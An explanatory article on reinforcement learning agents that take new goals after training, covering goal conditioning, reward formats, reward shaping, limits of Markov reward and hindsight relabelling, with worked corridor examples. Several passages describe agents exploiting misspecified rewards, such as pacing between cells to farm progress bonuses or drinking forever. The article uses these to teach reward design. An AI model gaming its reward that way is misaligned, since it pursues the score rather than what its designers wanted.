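# Giving reinforcement learning agents new goals: generalisation to unseen rewards, and the trade-off between goals that are easy to state and goals that are easy to optimise

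## What does it mean to give a trained agent a new goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Researchers have used it to master Go, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control the magnets around a fusion plasma. Usually the designer writes one rule for scoring behaviour, and the agent trains on it, often for millions of steps, and becomes good at that one task. If a robot arm has learnt to open a drawer, its user has no way to ask it to close the drawer instead. Several lines of research try to build agents that can take a new goal after training and act on it, whether the goal is given as a picture of the desired result, a scoring rule, a formula or a sentence.

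### States, rewards and policies

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. The transition function, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. The reward function assigns a number to each state or step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

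The agent acts in episodes, each a run from a starting state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A policy π(s) is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state s, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A policy's value function gives, for each state, the expected return from starting there and following the policy.

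As an example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 3 and at each step can move left, move right or stay. Reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, multiplied by 0.9 for each step taken. (Textbook formulas often leave the first step undiscounted, which would divide all the returns below by 0.9 without changing any comparison.) If the goal is cell 5, the best policy is to move right in every cell. From cell 3 this takes two steps, so the return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The value function of this policy is 0.9 in cell 4, 0.81 in cell 3, 0.73 in cell 2 and 0.66 in cell 1.

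If the goal moves to cell 1, the trained agent still walks right and earns nothing. The reward function determined which actions the learning algorithm reinforced during training, but the finished policy takes only the cell number as input, so it chooses the same actions as before. The stored values don't help either, because they measure closeness to cell 5.

### A family of tasks

Giving an agent a new goal changes its reward but not its environment. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) represents this as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each reward function in some set, that all have the same states, actions, dynamics, starting distribution and discount factor. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example of an agent in an empty grid. When the goal moves from the right of the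 grid to the left, the agent has to move left instead of right to earn the reward, but each move still takes it to the same square as before.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on a broader formalism that also covers changes other than a new goal. This is the contextual Markov decision process, a collection of tasks indexed by a variable c, the context. The context may be a random seed, an identity number or a list of parameters, and it stays the same for a whole episode. It can affect the reward, the dynamics, the starting state and what the agent sees, but not the set of actions. A change of goal is the case in which c affects only the reward function. The agent is trained on one set of contexts and scored by its average return on another.

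Many papers also report the generalisation gap, which is the training return minus the test return. Kirk and colleagues advise against relying on it alone, because an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. A poor test score does not show whether the agent has lost its skill or is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

### Zero-shot performance, adaptation and retraining

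The most demanding standard for an agent trained on many goals is zero-shot performance, which means doing well on a new goal with no further training. Definitions differ on what the agent may do instead. Kirk and colleagues let a policy with memory adjust itself within the single test episode. Di Ventura and colleagues rule out extra training, planning (working out new behaviour by reasoning through possible futures) and "substantial computation", although they concede that nobody has fixed how much is substantial. Some methods commonly accepted as zero-shot have to search through a store of learnt policies before they can act.

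Meta-reinforcement learning allows the agent a few attempts at the new goal. The agent first practises on a distribution of tasks until it has learnt how to learn other tasks from that distribution. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that must find a hidden goal on a circle around its starting point. After meta-training, the agent adapts within a handful of episodes, whereas a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions with the environment. However, meta-training needs far more data than ordinary training, and the resulting learning procedure may work less well on tasks unlike those the agent practised on.

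If neither of these works, the remaining option is to retrain the agent. Any standard algorithm will do, but this option takes the most effort from the person, who must write a new reward function and then wait for the agent to learn all over again.

### Why the goal has to be an input

In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) proposed an informal rule for benchmark designers: there should exist one policy that is optimal on every task, in training and in testing. A multi-task agent depends on this condition. Image classification satisfies it because each picture has one correct label, so a function that labels every picture correctly always exists, even if it is hard to find. In reinforcement learning, however, two tasks can require different actions in the same state. Irpan and Song give the example of a simulated robot under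 different strengths of gravity. If the robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, it cannot tell from a single observation how strong gravity is. The best action depends on gravity, so a policy that uses only the current observation cannot be optimal at every strength.

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, reduces the problem to one choice. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that sees the context can earn 1 every time, but if both contexts are equally likely, an agent that doesn't see it averages 0.5 whatever it does.

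In the corridor, the agent can at least search for the goal, and we can calculate how much reward it loses by not knowing where the goal is. Suppose the goal is cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability. An agent that is told which walks straight there and earns 0.81. An agent that is not told must try one end first. If it guesses right, it also earns 0.81. If it guesses wrong, it has used two steps and needs four more to reach the other end, so it earns 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. Its average is 0.67, which is 0.14 less than if it had been told.

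Even that plan requires memory, because the agent moves left through cell 2 on the way out and must move right through the same cell on the way back. A policy that sees only the current cell cannot do both. More generally, Beck and colleagues state that when the task is hidden, the best policy depends on the history of the agent's observations, which must include the rewards, or on an adequate summary of that history. The table also includes two policies without memory. One always moves left, and the other chooses left or right with equal probability in each of the three middle cells and turns back at the ends.

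| Agent | Goal in cell 1 | Goal in cell 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Not told, has memory, tries left first | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Not told, no memory, tosses a coin | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Not told, no memory, always moves left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |

If the goal then stays the same for several episodes, an agent that remembers it has to search only once. Over ten episodes it averages about 0.80, which is close to what the informed agent gets. This is the argument for meta-reinforcement learning. The approach's weakness is that the agent still has to search on its first attempt, which may be the one that matters.

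Irpan and Song describe two ways to restore the principle. The designer can add the hidden parameter to the state, or give the policy its own history so that it can infer the parameter. History works well for gravity, because the policy can soon infer it from how the robot moves. But in the corridor, the goal's location doesn't affect how the agent moves in response to its actions, so the policy can infer the location only from the reward at the end of a walk. The usual solution is therefore a goal-conditioned policy, π(s, g), which takes a description g of the goal along with the state. The single rule "move towards g" is then optimal whichever end of the corridor the goal is at.

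The agent needs to be told its goal only when goals conflict. If the goal were always cell 4 or cell 5, moving right would be best either way. Irpan and Song argue that when goals do conflict and the policy does not receive the goal as input, training itself goes wrong. With few tasks, the agent learns behaviour that suits some of them and ignores the others. As the number of tasks grows, it drifts towards an average of incompatible policies, which performs poorly.

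A single policy can be optimal across goals if the agent is told the goal, but the agent still has to learn that policy. Researchers commonly append the context to the state as an extra input. Biedenkapp calls this "no silver bullet" and notes that it suits some algorithms better than others. Benjamins and colleagues found that even simple, well-known environments became challenging once they varied the context.

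### Goals between, across and beyond the training goals

How much an agent must generalise depends on where the new goal lies in relation to the old ones. Kirk and colleagues distinguish interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation. They illustrate these with friction and gravity, but the distinction also applies to goals. For example, suppose an agent is trained to reach points (x, y) on the floor of a large square room, and every training goal lies along one of two walls, with one coordinate at 0 and the other between 0 and 5. Reaching an unseen goal at (2.5, 0) requires interpolation, because it lies between training goals. A goal at (4, 4) requires combinatorial interpolation, because the agent has seen x = 4 and y = 4 separately but never together. A goal at (8, 0) requires extrapolation, because it lies outside the training range.

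Kirk and colleagues expect difficulty to rise in roughly that order. They think extrapolation is unlikely with standard methods, because training does nothing to make the policy act correctly on values it has never met. This is their judgement of the field, which they did not test experimentally. They also expect the variety of the training goals to matter. An agent that has seen x and y both change at once has some evidence that the two are independent, which an agent that has only walked along the walls lacks.

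A goal that lies between training goals can still need new behaviour, because the behaviour may not change smoothly as the description of the goal does. Suppose the corridor agent can start in any cell and trains only on goals 1 and 5. It learns to move left everywhere for goal 1 and right everywhere for goal 5. Goal 3 is halfway between them, but it requires moving right from cell 2 and left from cell 4, a combination that neither training goal required.

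### Why every method needs assumptions

No method can cope with arbitrary new goals. Kirk and colleagues think it is almost certainly impossible to prove any guarantee about performance on unseen contexts from the contextual formalism alone. They do not prove this, but the corridor shows the difficulty. Suppose the label A meant cell 1 in training and the label B meant cell 5. The person now gives the agent a new label, C, which could mean either end. Whichever end the agent tries first, C may mean the other. If both meanings are equally likely, the label carries no information, and no policy can average more than 0.67, the same as an agent that was told nothing. The agent can do better only if something connects the new label to the old ones. Using cell numbers as labels would provide that connection if the agent can rely on the numbers being in the same order as the cells.

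The most common assumption is that training goals and test goals come from the same distribution. Other assumptions concern the structure of the tasks. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) requires that the agent observes the context, that the context is fixed during an episode, and that the possible contexts form a convex set, which means that every point on a straight line between two possible contexts is also a possible context. An assumption that helps with one kind of novelty may do harm with another, and Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to say when theirs would hinder the agent. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that even methods that generalise across reward functions fit less well on rewards far from those they trained on.

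### How little research varied the reward

For a long time researchers gave more attention to other kinds of novelty than to new goals. The survey by Kirk and colleagues, published in its final form in 2023, catalogued 55 environments for testing generalisation. The starting state, which includes the layout, varied in 42 of them, the appearance in 29, the reward in 20 and the dynamics in 19. Ten environments varied only the appearance and nine only the state, but none varied only the reward. Unless the researcher could hold the other factors fixed, an agent that failed in one of the 20 might have failed because of the new goal or because of something else that changed with it. Most of the methods in the survey also dealt with appearance or state, and Kirk and colleagues called variation in reward "very under-studied".

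That describes the field a few years ago. Di Ventura and colleagues report growing attention to agents that can take any reward function, and more than half of the sixteen methods in their list, which they do not claim is complete, date from 2024 or later. The general problem remains. Biedenkapp wrote in 2026 that learned policies often fail outside their training distribution.

Researchers had a practical reason for neglecting changes in reward. Recolouring a simulator or rearranging its objects is fairly easy, but a designer who varies the reward must also decide how to tell the agent its new goal. Kirk and colleagues suspected that the ways of specifying a goal that make optimisation tractable are not the ones most useful in the real world.

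## Why might the goals people can state easily be hard to optimise?

In one sentence near the end of their survey, Kirk and colleagues write that "there is likely a trade-off" between tractability and usefulness. They offer this as a conjecture, without testing it or defining either property, but their examples suggest what they mean. They call a target state a simple style of goal specification, ask for benchmarks that go beyond it, and praise two projects that use ordinary language. Testing the conjecture would first require working out what makes a goal format useful to a person and what makes it tractable for a learning algorithm.

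### What a person needs

Some ways of stating a goal take more effort or expertise than others. *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) describes a maze with coloured rooms. A person has to know a room's coordinates to write an ordinary reward function for reaching it, but not to say "go to the blue room".

A format for stating goals must also be able to express what people want. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected 98 single-player games that people had invented in a simulated child's bedroom. Some of these games can't be captured by a target state. In one, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The researchers split the games into 126 abstract building blocks. The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared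 only once. A short list of goal types would therefore cover much of what these people came up with but miss many rare ones. However, people instructing a household robot may be less imaginative than people inventing games.

Even if a format can express a goal, the person may state it wrongly or leave something out, so fidelity is a separate criterion from expressiveness. For example, if the target state is a cup on the table, an agent that knocks over a vase on the way still reaches it. Davidson and colleagues translated their participants' games by hand into a formal language and acknowledged that the translation probably lost some information.

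Errors in a goal do less damage if the person can find them. Anyone can look at a picture of a tidy room and see whether it shows what they want. A list of numerical rewards is much harder to check, and the person may discover a mistake only from the trained agent's behaviour. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that each correction then requires another full training run.

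### What a learning algorithm needs

An algorithm learns faster if feedback comes often and depends on what the agent has just done. It also needs a test of success that takes little effort to run. A program can compare two cell numbers at every step of training with very little computation, but a person cannot watch and judge every attempt.

When the goal is an input to the policy, its encoding should also be compact and place goals that call for similar behaviour close together, so that what the agent learns about one goal carries over to nearby ones. Unlike coordinates in an open room, sentences often don't place goals this way. For example, "put the cup on the shelf" and "put the cup under the shelf" differ by one word but require different movements.

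An agent that must handle unseen goals also needs many goals to train on. A program can generate thousands of random target positions in a second, but collecting thousands of varied instructions from people takes time and money.

### Eight formats compared

The table rates eight formats on these criteria, with the person's four first and then the algorithm's four. Feature weights are numbers that set how much the agent values each item on a fixed list of measurements, such as speed or energy use. Preferences are judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating what must happen and in what order. The ratings are rough judgements and assume that the agent trains directly on each format, without translation.

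| Format | Effort | Range | Fidelity | Checking | Feedback | Success test | Encoding | Supply of training goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | Low, given the coordinates | End results only | Exact about the end, blank about the route | Easy | Sparse | Cheap | Compact | Plentiful |
| Target image | Low, given a picture | End results only | Includes irrelevant detail | Easy | Sparse | Difficult | Large | Plentiful |
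| Reward function | High | Wide | Prone to error | Hard | Sparse or dense | Cheap | No natural one | Easy at random, hard to make realistic |
| Feature weights | Moderate | Only the listed features | Depends on guessed weights | Hard | Usually dense | Cheap | Very compact | Plentiful |
| Demonstrations | Moderate | What the person can perform | Purpose unclear | Moderate | Dense, for imitation | None built in | Large | Costly |
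| Preferences | Low for each, but many needed | Wide | Improves with number | Hard | None until a model learns from them | Needs a person | Large | Costly |
| Temporal logic | High without training | Wide, especially for sequences | Exact if correct | Moderate | Sparse | Cheap, given detectors for each event | Structured | Plentiful |
| Ordinary language | Lowest | Widest | Often ambiguous | Easy to read, hard to verify | None | Difficult | Variable | Easy from templates, costly from people |

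Target states and ordinary language fit the conjecture well. Target states are easy for the algorithm to optimise, and it can even reuse a failed attempt as practice for the state it happened to reach (relabelling), but they cover few of the goals people have. Ordinary language covers many more of those goals but is harder to optimise.

The other formats fit this pattern less closely. Feature weights give the algorithm nearly everything it needs, but no choice of weights can produce some reasonable compromises. Suppose one policy scores 1 for speed and 0 for economy, a second scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.4 on both. If the two weights add up to 1, the larger is at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always gets at least 0.5, while the balanced one gets 0.4. Roy notes that this is a general limitation of weighted sums.

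Kirk and colleagues observe that demonstrations are often quicker to produce than a reward function. But a demonstration shows how to do a task, when the person may only want to say what the task is. It can also fit more than one goal. Someone who walks from cell 3 of the corridor to cell 5 may want to be in cell 5 or to get away from cell 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) discusses combining several kinds of data, since each may remove some of the ambiguity left by the others.

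Edwards and colleagues made a small direct comparison by training a network to score how well a picture of the agent's current state matched a goal given in another form. They then checked on 5,000 new pairs whether the right goal got the best score. When the goal was an image from the agent's own environment, the match was always right. In the maze it was right 98.6% of the time for spoken commands and 98% for hand signs. In a second task, where the agent had to play a tune on a piano, accuracy was 90.4% for a guitar recording of the tune and 88.8% for its sheet music. Accuracy was therefore a little lower with the more convenient formats. However, the researchers generated these goals automatically, for instance by changing the pitch of a few recorded commands, and real requests would vary far more.

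In that experiment, the network translated the person's goal into a reward, and the agent trained on that reward. Any system that does this, whether by learning a reward function or by generating code for one, can let the person state the goal in one format and the algorithm optimise it in another. The difficulty is then in translating the goal accurately. Most such systems still produce a reward function, so it matters how easy reward functions are to learn from and how well people write them.

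### Sparse and dense rewards

The corridor agent's reward is sparse because it is 1 for reaching cell 5 and zero everywhere else. With a dense reward, the agent would also earn something for progress along the way. Roy describes sparse rewards as often natural to specify but difficult to learn from. Until the agent reaches the goal by chance, every action earns zero, so the algorithm has nothing to indicate which actions are better.

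In a corridor of five cells, an agent that moves left or right at random and turns back at the wall takes 12 steps on average to get from cell 3 to cell 5. In a corridor of 101 cells, the same agent takes 7,500 steps on average to get from the middle to the end, 50 cells away. Other tasks are much harder to complete by chance. If success requires ten particular actions in a row, with four to choose from each time, about one random attempt in a million succeeds.

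More frequent rewards don't always help an agent learn. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) give the example of a reward of −1 in every state except the goal. This reward is dense, but it doesn't indicate which way the agent should go. They argue that a good reward should be aligned with the designer's aim and quickly indicate which action is best.

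A bonus for progress gives the agent that kind of guidance, but it can change the goal. Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every step towards cell 5, and rewards on the k-th step are still multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. An agent that walks straight from cell 3 to cell 5 collects two bonuses and the final reward, for a return of 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.81 ≈ 1.67. An agent that paces between cells 3 and 4 forever collects a bonus on every odd-numbered step and is not penalised for stepping back, so its return is 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.81 + 0.45 × 0.81² + … = 0.45 / 0.19 ≈ 2.37. Pacing is now the optimal policy, and a better learning algorithm would only find it sooner. Roy describes the same failure in navigation, where an agent runs in circles to earn its reward for "making progress".

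Walking straight to the goal would still have been better if the bonus were below about 0.27. With a discount factor of 0.99, that limit drops to about 0.02, because the agent then values distant bonuses almost as much as immediate ones. A bonus that a designer found by experiment may therefore fail after they change the discount factor, even though that setting seems to have nothing to do with the goal.

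### Adding guidance without changing the goal

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus, called potential-based shaping, that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it goes back.

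In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to cell 5, so that it is −2 in cell 3, −1 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 5. The step from 3 to 4 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and the step from 4 to 5 gives 0 + 1 = 1, on top of the reward for arriving. Stepping back from 4 to 3 gives −0.8. Walking straight to the goal gives a total shaping reward of 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.8. Each cycle of pacing between 3 and 4 gives 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.342, before discounting for the cycles that came before it, so pacing forever also gives a total of 0.342 / 0.19 = 1.8.

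| Reward function | Straight to cell 5 | Pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.81 | 0 |
| With 0.5 for each step towards the goal | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| With potential-based shaping | 2.61 | 1.80 |

The two totals agree because nearly all the terms cancel. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, and the extra step of discounting makes the two amounts equal. After K steps from a starting state s₀, only γᴷ⁺¹Φ(s_K) − γΦ(s₀) remains. If the episode goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, provided the potential is bounded. If the episode ends at the goal, the first term is zero because Φ is zero there. That leaves −γΦ(s₀), which in the corridor is −0.9 × (−2) = 1.8. This amount depends only on where the agent started, so it is the same for every policy and doesn't change their ranking. If an end state has a nonzero potential,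 the ranking can change, because the remaining sum then also depends on when and where the episode ended.

The paper also proves that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or positive linear rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. A bonus of 0.2 per step is harmless in the corridor only because of the layout and discount factor. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in earlier shaping schemes to bonuses not derived from a potential, and show how to build potentials from distances or subgoals. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* later extended the result to describe all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

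Potential-based shaping lets a person state the sparse goal while the algorithm gets frequent feedback, but somebody has to supply the potential. The ideal one for the corridor is 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and so on, with 0 at the goal. With it, every correct move scores zero and every wrong one scores less, so the agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But these numbers are the best policy's returns divided by 0.9, so the designer would have to solve the task first. A rough potential based on distance to the goal takes less work, and in an open room the same formula works for every target position. In a maze, though, straight-line distance draws the agent into dead ends beside the goal. The best policy doesn't change, but the agent may take longer to find it.

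How much shaping helps also depends on the algorithm. Many algorithms keep Q-values, estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent that learns with shaping makes the same updates as one that learns without it but starts with Q-values set by the potential. Shaping therefore supplies a first guess at the Q-values, which experience then corrects. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly, by estimating which small changes would raise the return. For these, Gupta and colleagues proved that shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. They also report settings in which it often made performance significantly worse. Roy, however, cites experiments in which shaping greatly sped up learning, and notes its continued use in large and difficult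 environments. These results are compatible if the benefit of shaping depends on how good the first guess is and whether the algorithm can use it.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

All of this assumes that some reward function captures the goal. Many researchers take this for granted as the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested how far the hypothesis holds for Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

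Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through a reward function. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The rankings may be partial, leaving some pairs unranked. A reward function expresses the task if the returns it produces from the starting state match what Alice specified. For a set of acceptable policies, this means that all of them earn the same return and every other policy earns less. Abel and colleagues proved that for each of these three kinds of task, there are some that no Markov reward function can express.

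The goal "always move in the same direction" is easy to state but hard to reward on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up or always down. The reward for moving left in one square cannot depend on what the agent does in the others, so it cannot reward consistency itself. The same problem arises in a smaller task with two states and two actions, A and B, where the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In the simplest case, the agent passes through both states whatever it does, so its return is the sum of one number for its choice in the first state and another for its choice in the second. The acceptable policies, AB and BA, together use the same four numbers as the unacceptable ones, AA and BB, so the two pairs have the same total return. If AB and BA both earn the maximum, AA and BB must earn it as well.

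Alice could solve this problem by letting the reward depend on the agent's history. But the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that such general rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Formal task languages track only the parts of the history that matter to the task.

To test how common it is for no reward function to express a task, Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. However, random sets of policies are a poor sample of what people want, and Roy considers the many benchmarks and working applications of reinforcement learning strong evidence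 that rewards can capture a very wide variety of tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markov reward function can express three kinds of task that people plausibly do care about: tasks with several objectives, tasks where the person cares about risk as well as the average result, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent is able to do as well as what it does.

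Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task in one of the three forms, and either finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first calculates how often each policy visits each state. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then solves a system of linear constraints to find rewards that rank the acceptable policies above the others.

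They tried this on a standard 4 × 3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. Alice accepted two policies, both extremely careful near the fire. An agent trained on the constructed reward soon learnt one of them. An agent trained on the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire learnt more slowly, and on average its final policy matched Alice's slightly less well. Here the constructed reward was both more faithful to what Alice wanted and easier to learn from, contrary to a simple trade-off. However, Alice had to write down complete acceptable policies, and a person who can do that has little need for the agent to learn.

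The constructed reward may also fail to express the task in a new environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a reward function can exist for a task in each of several environments even though no single one works in all of them. The instruction "keep going the way you started" applies in any building, but a person writing a reward function for it may need to know which building the agent will be in.

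### How well experts write reward functions

Even when a task has a simple and correct reward function, people may not write it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The paper then studied the consequences in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry.

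A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The true score corresponds to 1 for both fed states and 0 for both hungry ones. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 other combinations and ranked the reward functions by the true score that the agents achieved during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update) and ranked them again. The rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function led to an average of between 87,000 and 102,000 fed steps over the whole of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only between 5,000 and 20,000 with a factor of 0.99.

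Changing the algorithm had similar effects. The rankings of 107 human-written reward functions under four algorithms were mostly unrelated. One reward function produced about 232,000 fed steps under one algorithm and 107 steps under another. A reward function can therefore be overfitted, working with the settings its designer used but failing with others. For two of the four algorithms, however, the best of the 107 reward functions was the plain score, which was also the easiest to state, so the conflict is not inevitable, at least in a game this small.

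To see how people arrive at such rewards, Booth and colleagues gave the game to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus for the ten best agents. The researchers then calculated which policy each reward function made optimal. The intended behaviour was optimal under 83% of the reward functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that the corners would vary, so more than half had written a reward function that did not correctly specify the task.

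One participant reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. The optimal policy was then to stand at the water and drink forever. As with the pacing in the corridor, steady reward from an intermediate state outweighed the goal. Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time. Nearly all (97%) added rewards for intermediate states, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Of these, 15 had earlier tried one that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

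The study covers one game, and an hour is less time than a real project would allow. Real projects also have harder tasks, more than four numbers to set and often no agreed score to check against, so their error rates could be higher or lower than the study's. Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as an algorithm setting to tune like any other. The first can be the reward that people find easiest to state and check, and the second can be the one the agent learns from best, as long as somebody judges the trained agent by the first.

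## How are agents trained to reach any state they are shown?

A target state is a state the agent must reach, given either directly or as an image. In the corridor, "cell 5" is a target state. For a robot arm, it could be a list of object positions or a photograph of the finished job. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is the field that studies how to train agents to reach such states. Di Ventura and colleagues treat it as a natural case of an agent that takes many reward functions, because the target state can serve as the task vector, the list of numbers that encodes the goal for the policy, so the designer need not invent one.

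### One value function for every goal

An ordinary value function is built for a single goal. Storing a separate function for each goal becomes impractical when there are many goals, and it prevents the agent from using what it learns about one goal to reach similar ones. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed training one network, V(s, g), to estimate the return from state s for an agent trying to reach goal g. A second version, Q(s, a, g), also takes an action, so the agent can choose the action with the highest estimate.

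In the corridor, the best return depends only on the distance to the goal, so it is 0.81 both from cell 1 to cell 3 and from cell 3 to cell 5. If a network fits these values by learning to predict them from distance, it will also give 0.81 from cell 2 to cell 4, even if it never trained on that pair.

Schaul and colleagues compared two designs. The simpler one joins the state and the goal into a single input. The other uses one network to turn the state into a short list of numbers, φ(s), and a second to turn the goal into another, ψ(g). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the value. To train this second design, the researchers first put known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found a short list for each row and column so that the lists approximately reproduced the table. They then trained the two networks to produce those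 lists from the states and goals. This was about ten times faster than training everything at once.

To test generalisation, the researchers scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for random actions to 1 for optimal ones. In the easiest test, every state and every goal had appeared in training, but some had never appeared together. The score fell only gradually as more of these pairs were hidden. In a harder test, the network trained on a random half of the possible goals in a small grid containing deadly lava, and it still gave useful values for the other half. In the hardest test, all the training goals were in the first three rooms of a four-room building. For goals in the fourth room, the score was 0.24, with a spread of 0.08, which is better than random but far from good. Even in this test the network had some help, because it had already met the fourth room's cells as states, though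 never as goals.

In these tests the researchers gave the network the correct values. Learning them from rewards was less stable, because each estimate then depends on other estimates that may be wrong. When its output was restricted to behave like a distance, the network generalised well if it trained on about a quarter of all state–goal pairs, though it did not become optimal. Training on one set of goals also helped the network adapt to new ones faster. It needed about 1,000 further samples to do well on them, so this was not zero-shot performance, but a network that started from scratch needed 100,000.

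### Learning from failed attempts

A shared value function is of little use if the reward is sparse and the agent never reaches any of its goals. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, dealt with this by treating each failure as a success at reaching somewhere else. This is relabelling, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a starting state and a goal. The agent tries to reach the goal with its current policy, plus some random actions so that it explores.
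2. Store each step of the attempt in a memory, with the state, action, next state, goal and reward.
3. Choose one or more substitute goals from the states that the agent did reach, such as the last one.
4. Store each step again with the substitute goal, and recalculate the reward as if the agent had been aiming there.
5. Train the network on random batches drawn from the whole memory, then begin another attempt.

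Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 3 and aims for cell 5, but moves right, left and left again, ending in cell 2. The last column of the table gives the Q-values that repeated training on these steps would produce for the substitute goal.

| Step | Reward with goal 5 | Reward with goal 2 | Q-value for goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from cell 3 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Left, from cell 4 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
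| Left, from cell 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

The attempt earned no reward with cell 5 as the goal, so it gives the algorithm no reason to prefer one action to another. If the goal is changed to cell 2, the algorithm can learn from the same three steps that moving left from cell 3 is better than moving right, and how to reach cell 2 from cell 4.

Relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A move left from cell 3 leads to cell 2 whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen by a policy other than the one it is training. The designer must also supply a rule that turns any state into a goal that the state satisfies, and a way to calculate the reward for any such goal.

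Andrychowicz and colleagues first demonstrated the method on a puzzle. The state is a string of n bits, and each action flips one of them. The agent starts from a random string and has n steps to reach a random target, with a reward of −1 for every step on which its string differs from the target. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, which allow 8,192 strings. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved it up to 50 bits, which allow more than 10¹⁵. The agent could have practised on only a tiny fraction of those targets, so it must have generalised to the rest. The puzzle suits generalisation unusually well, though, because whether to flip a bit doesn't depend on the other bits.

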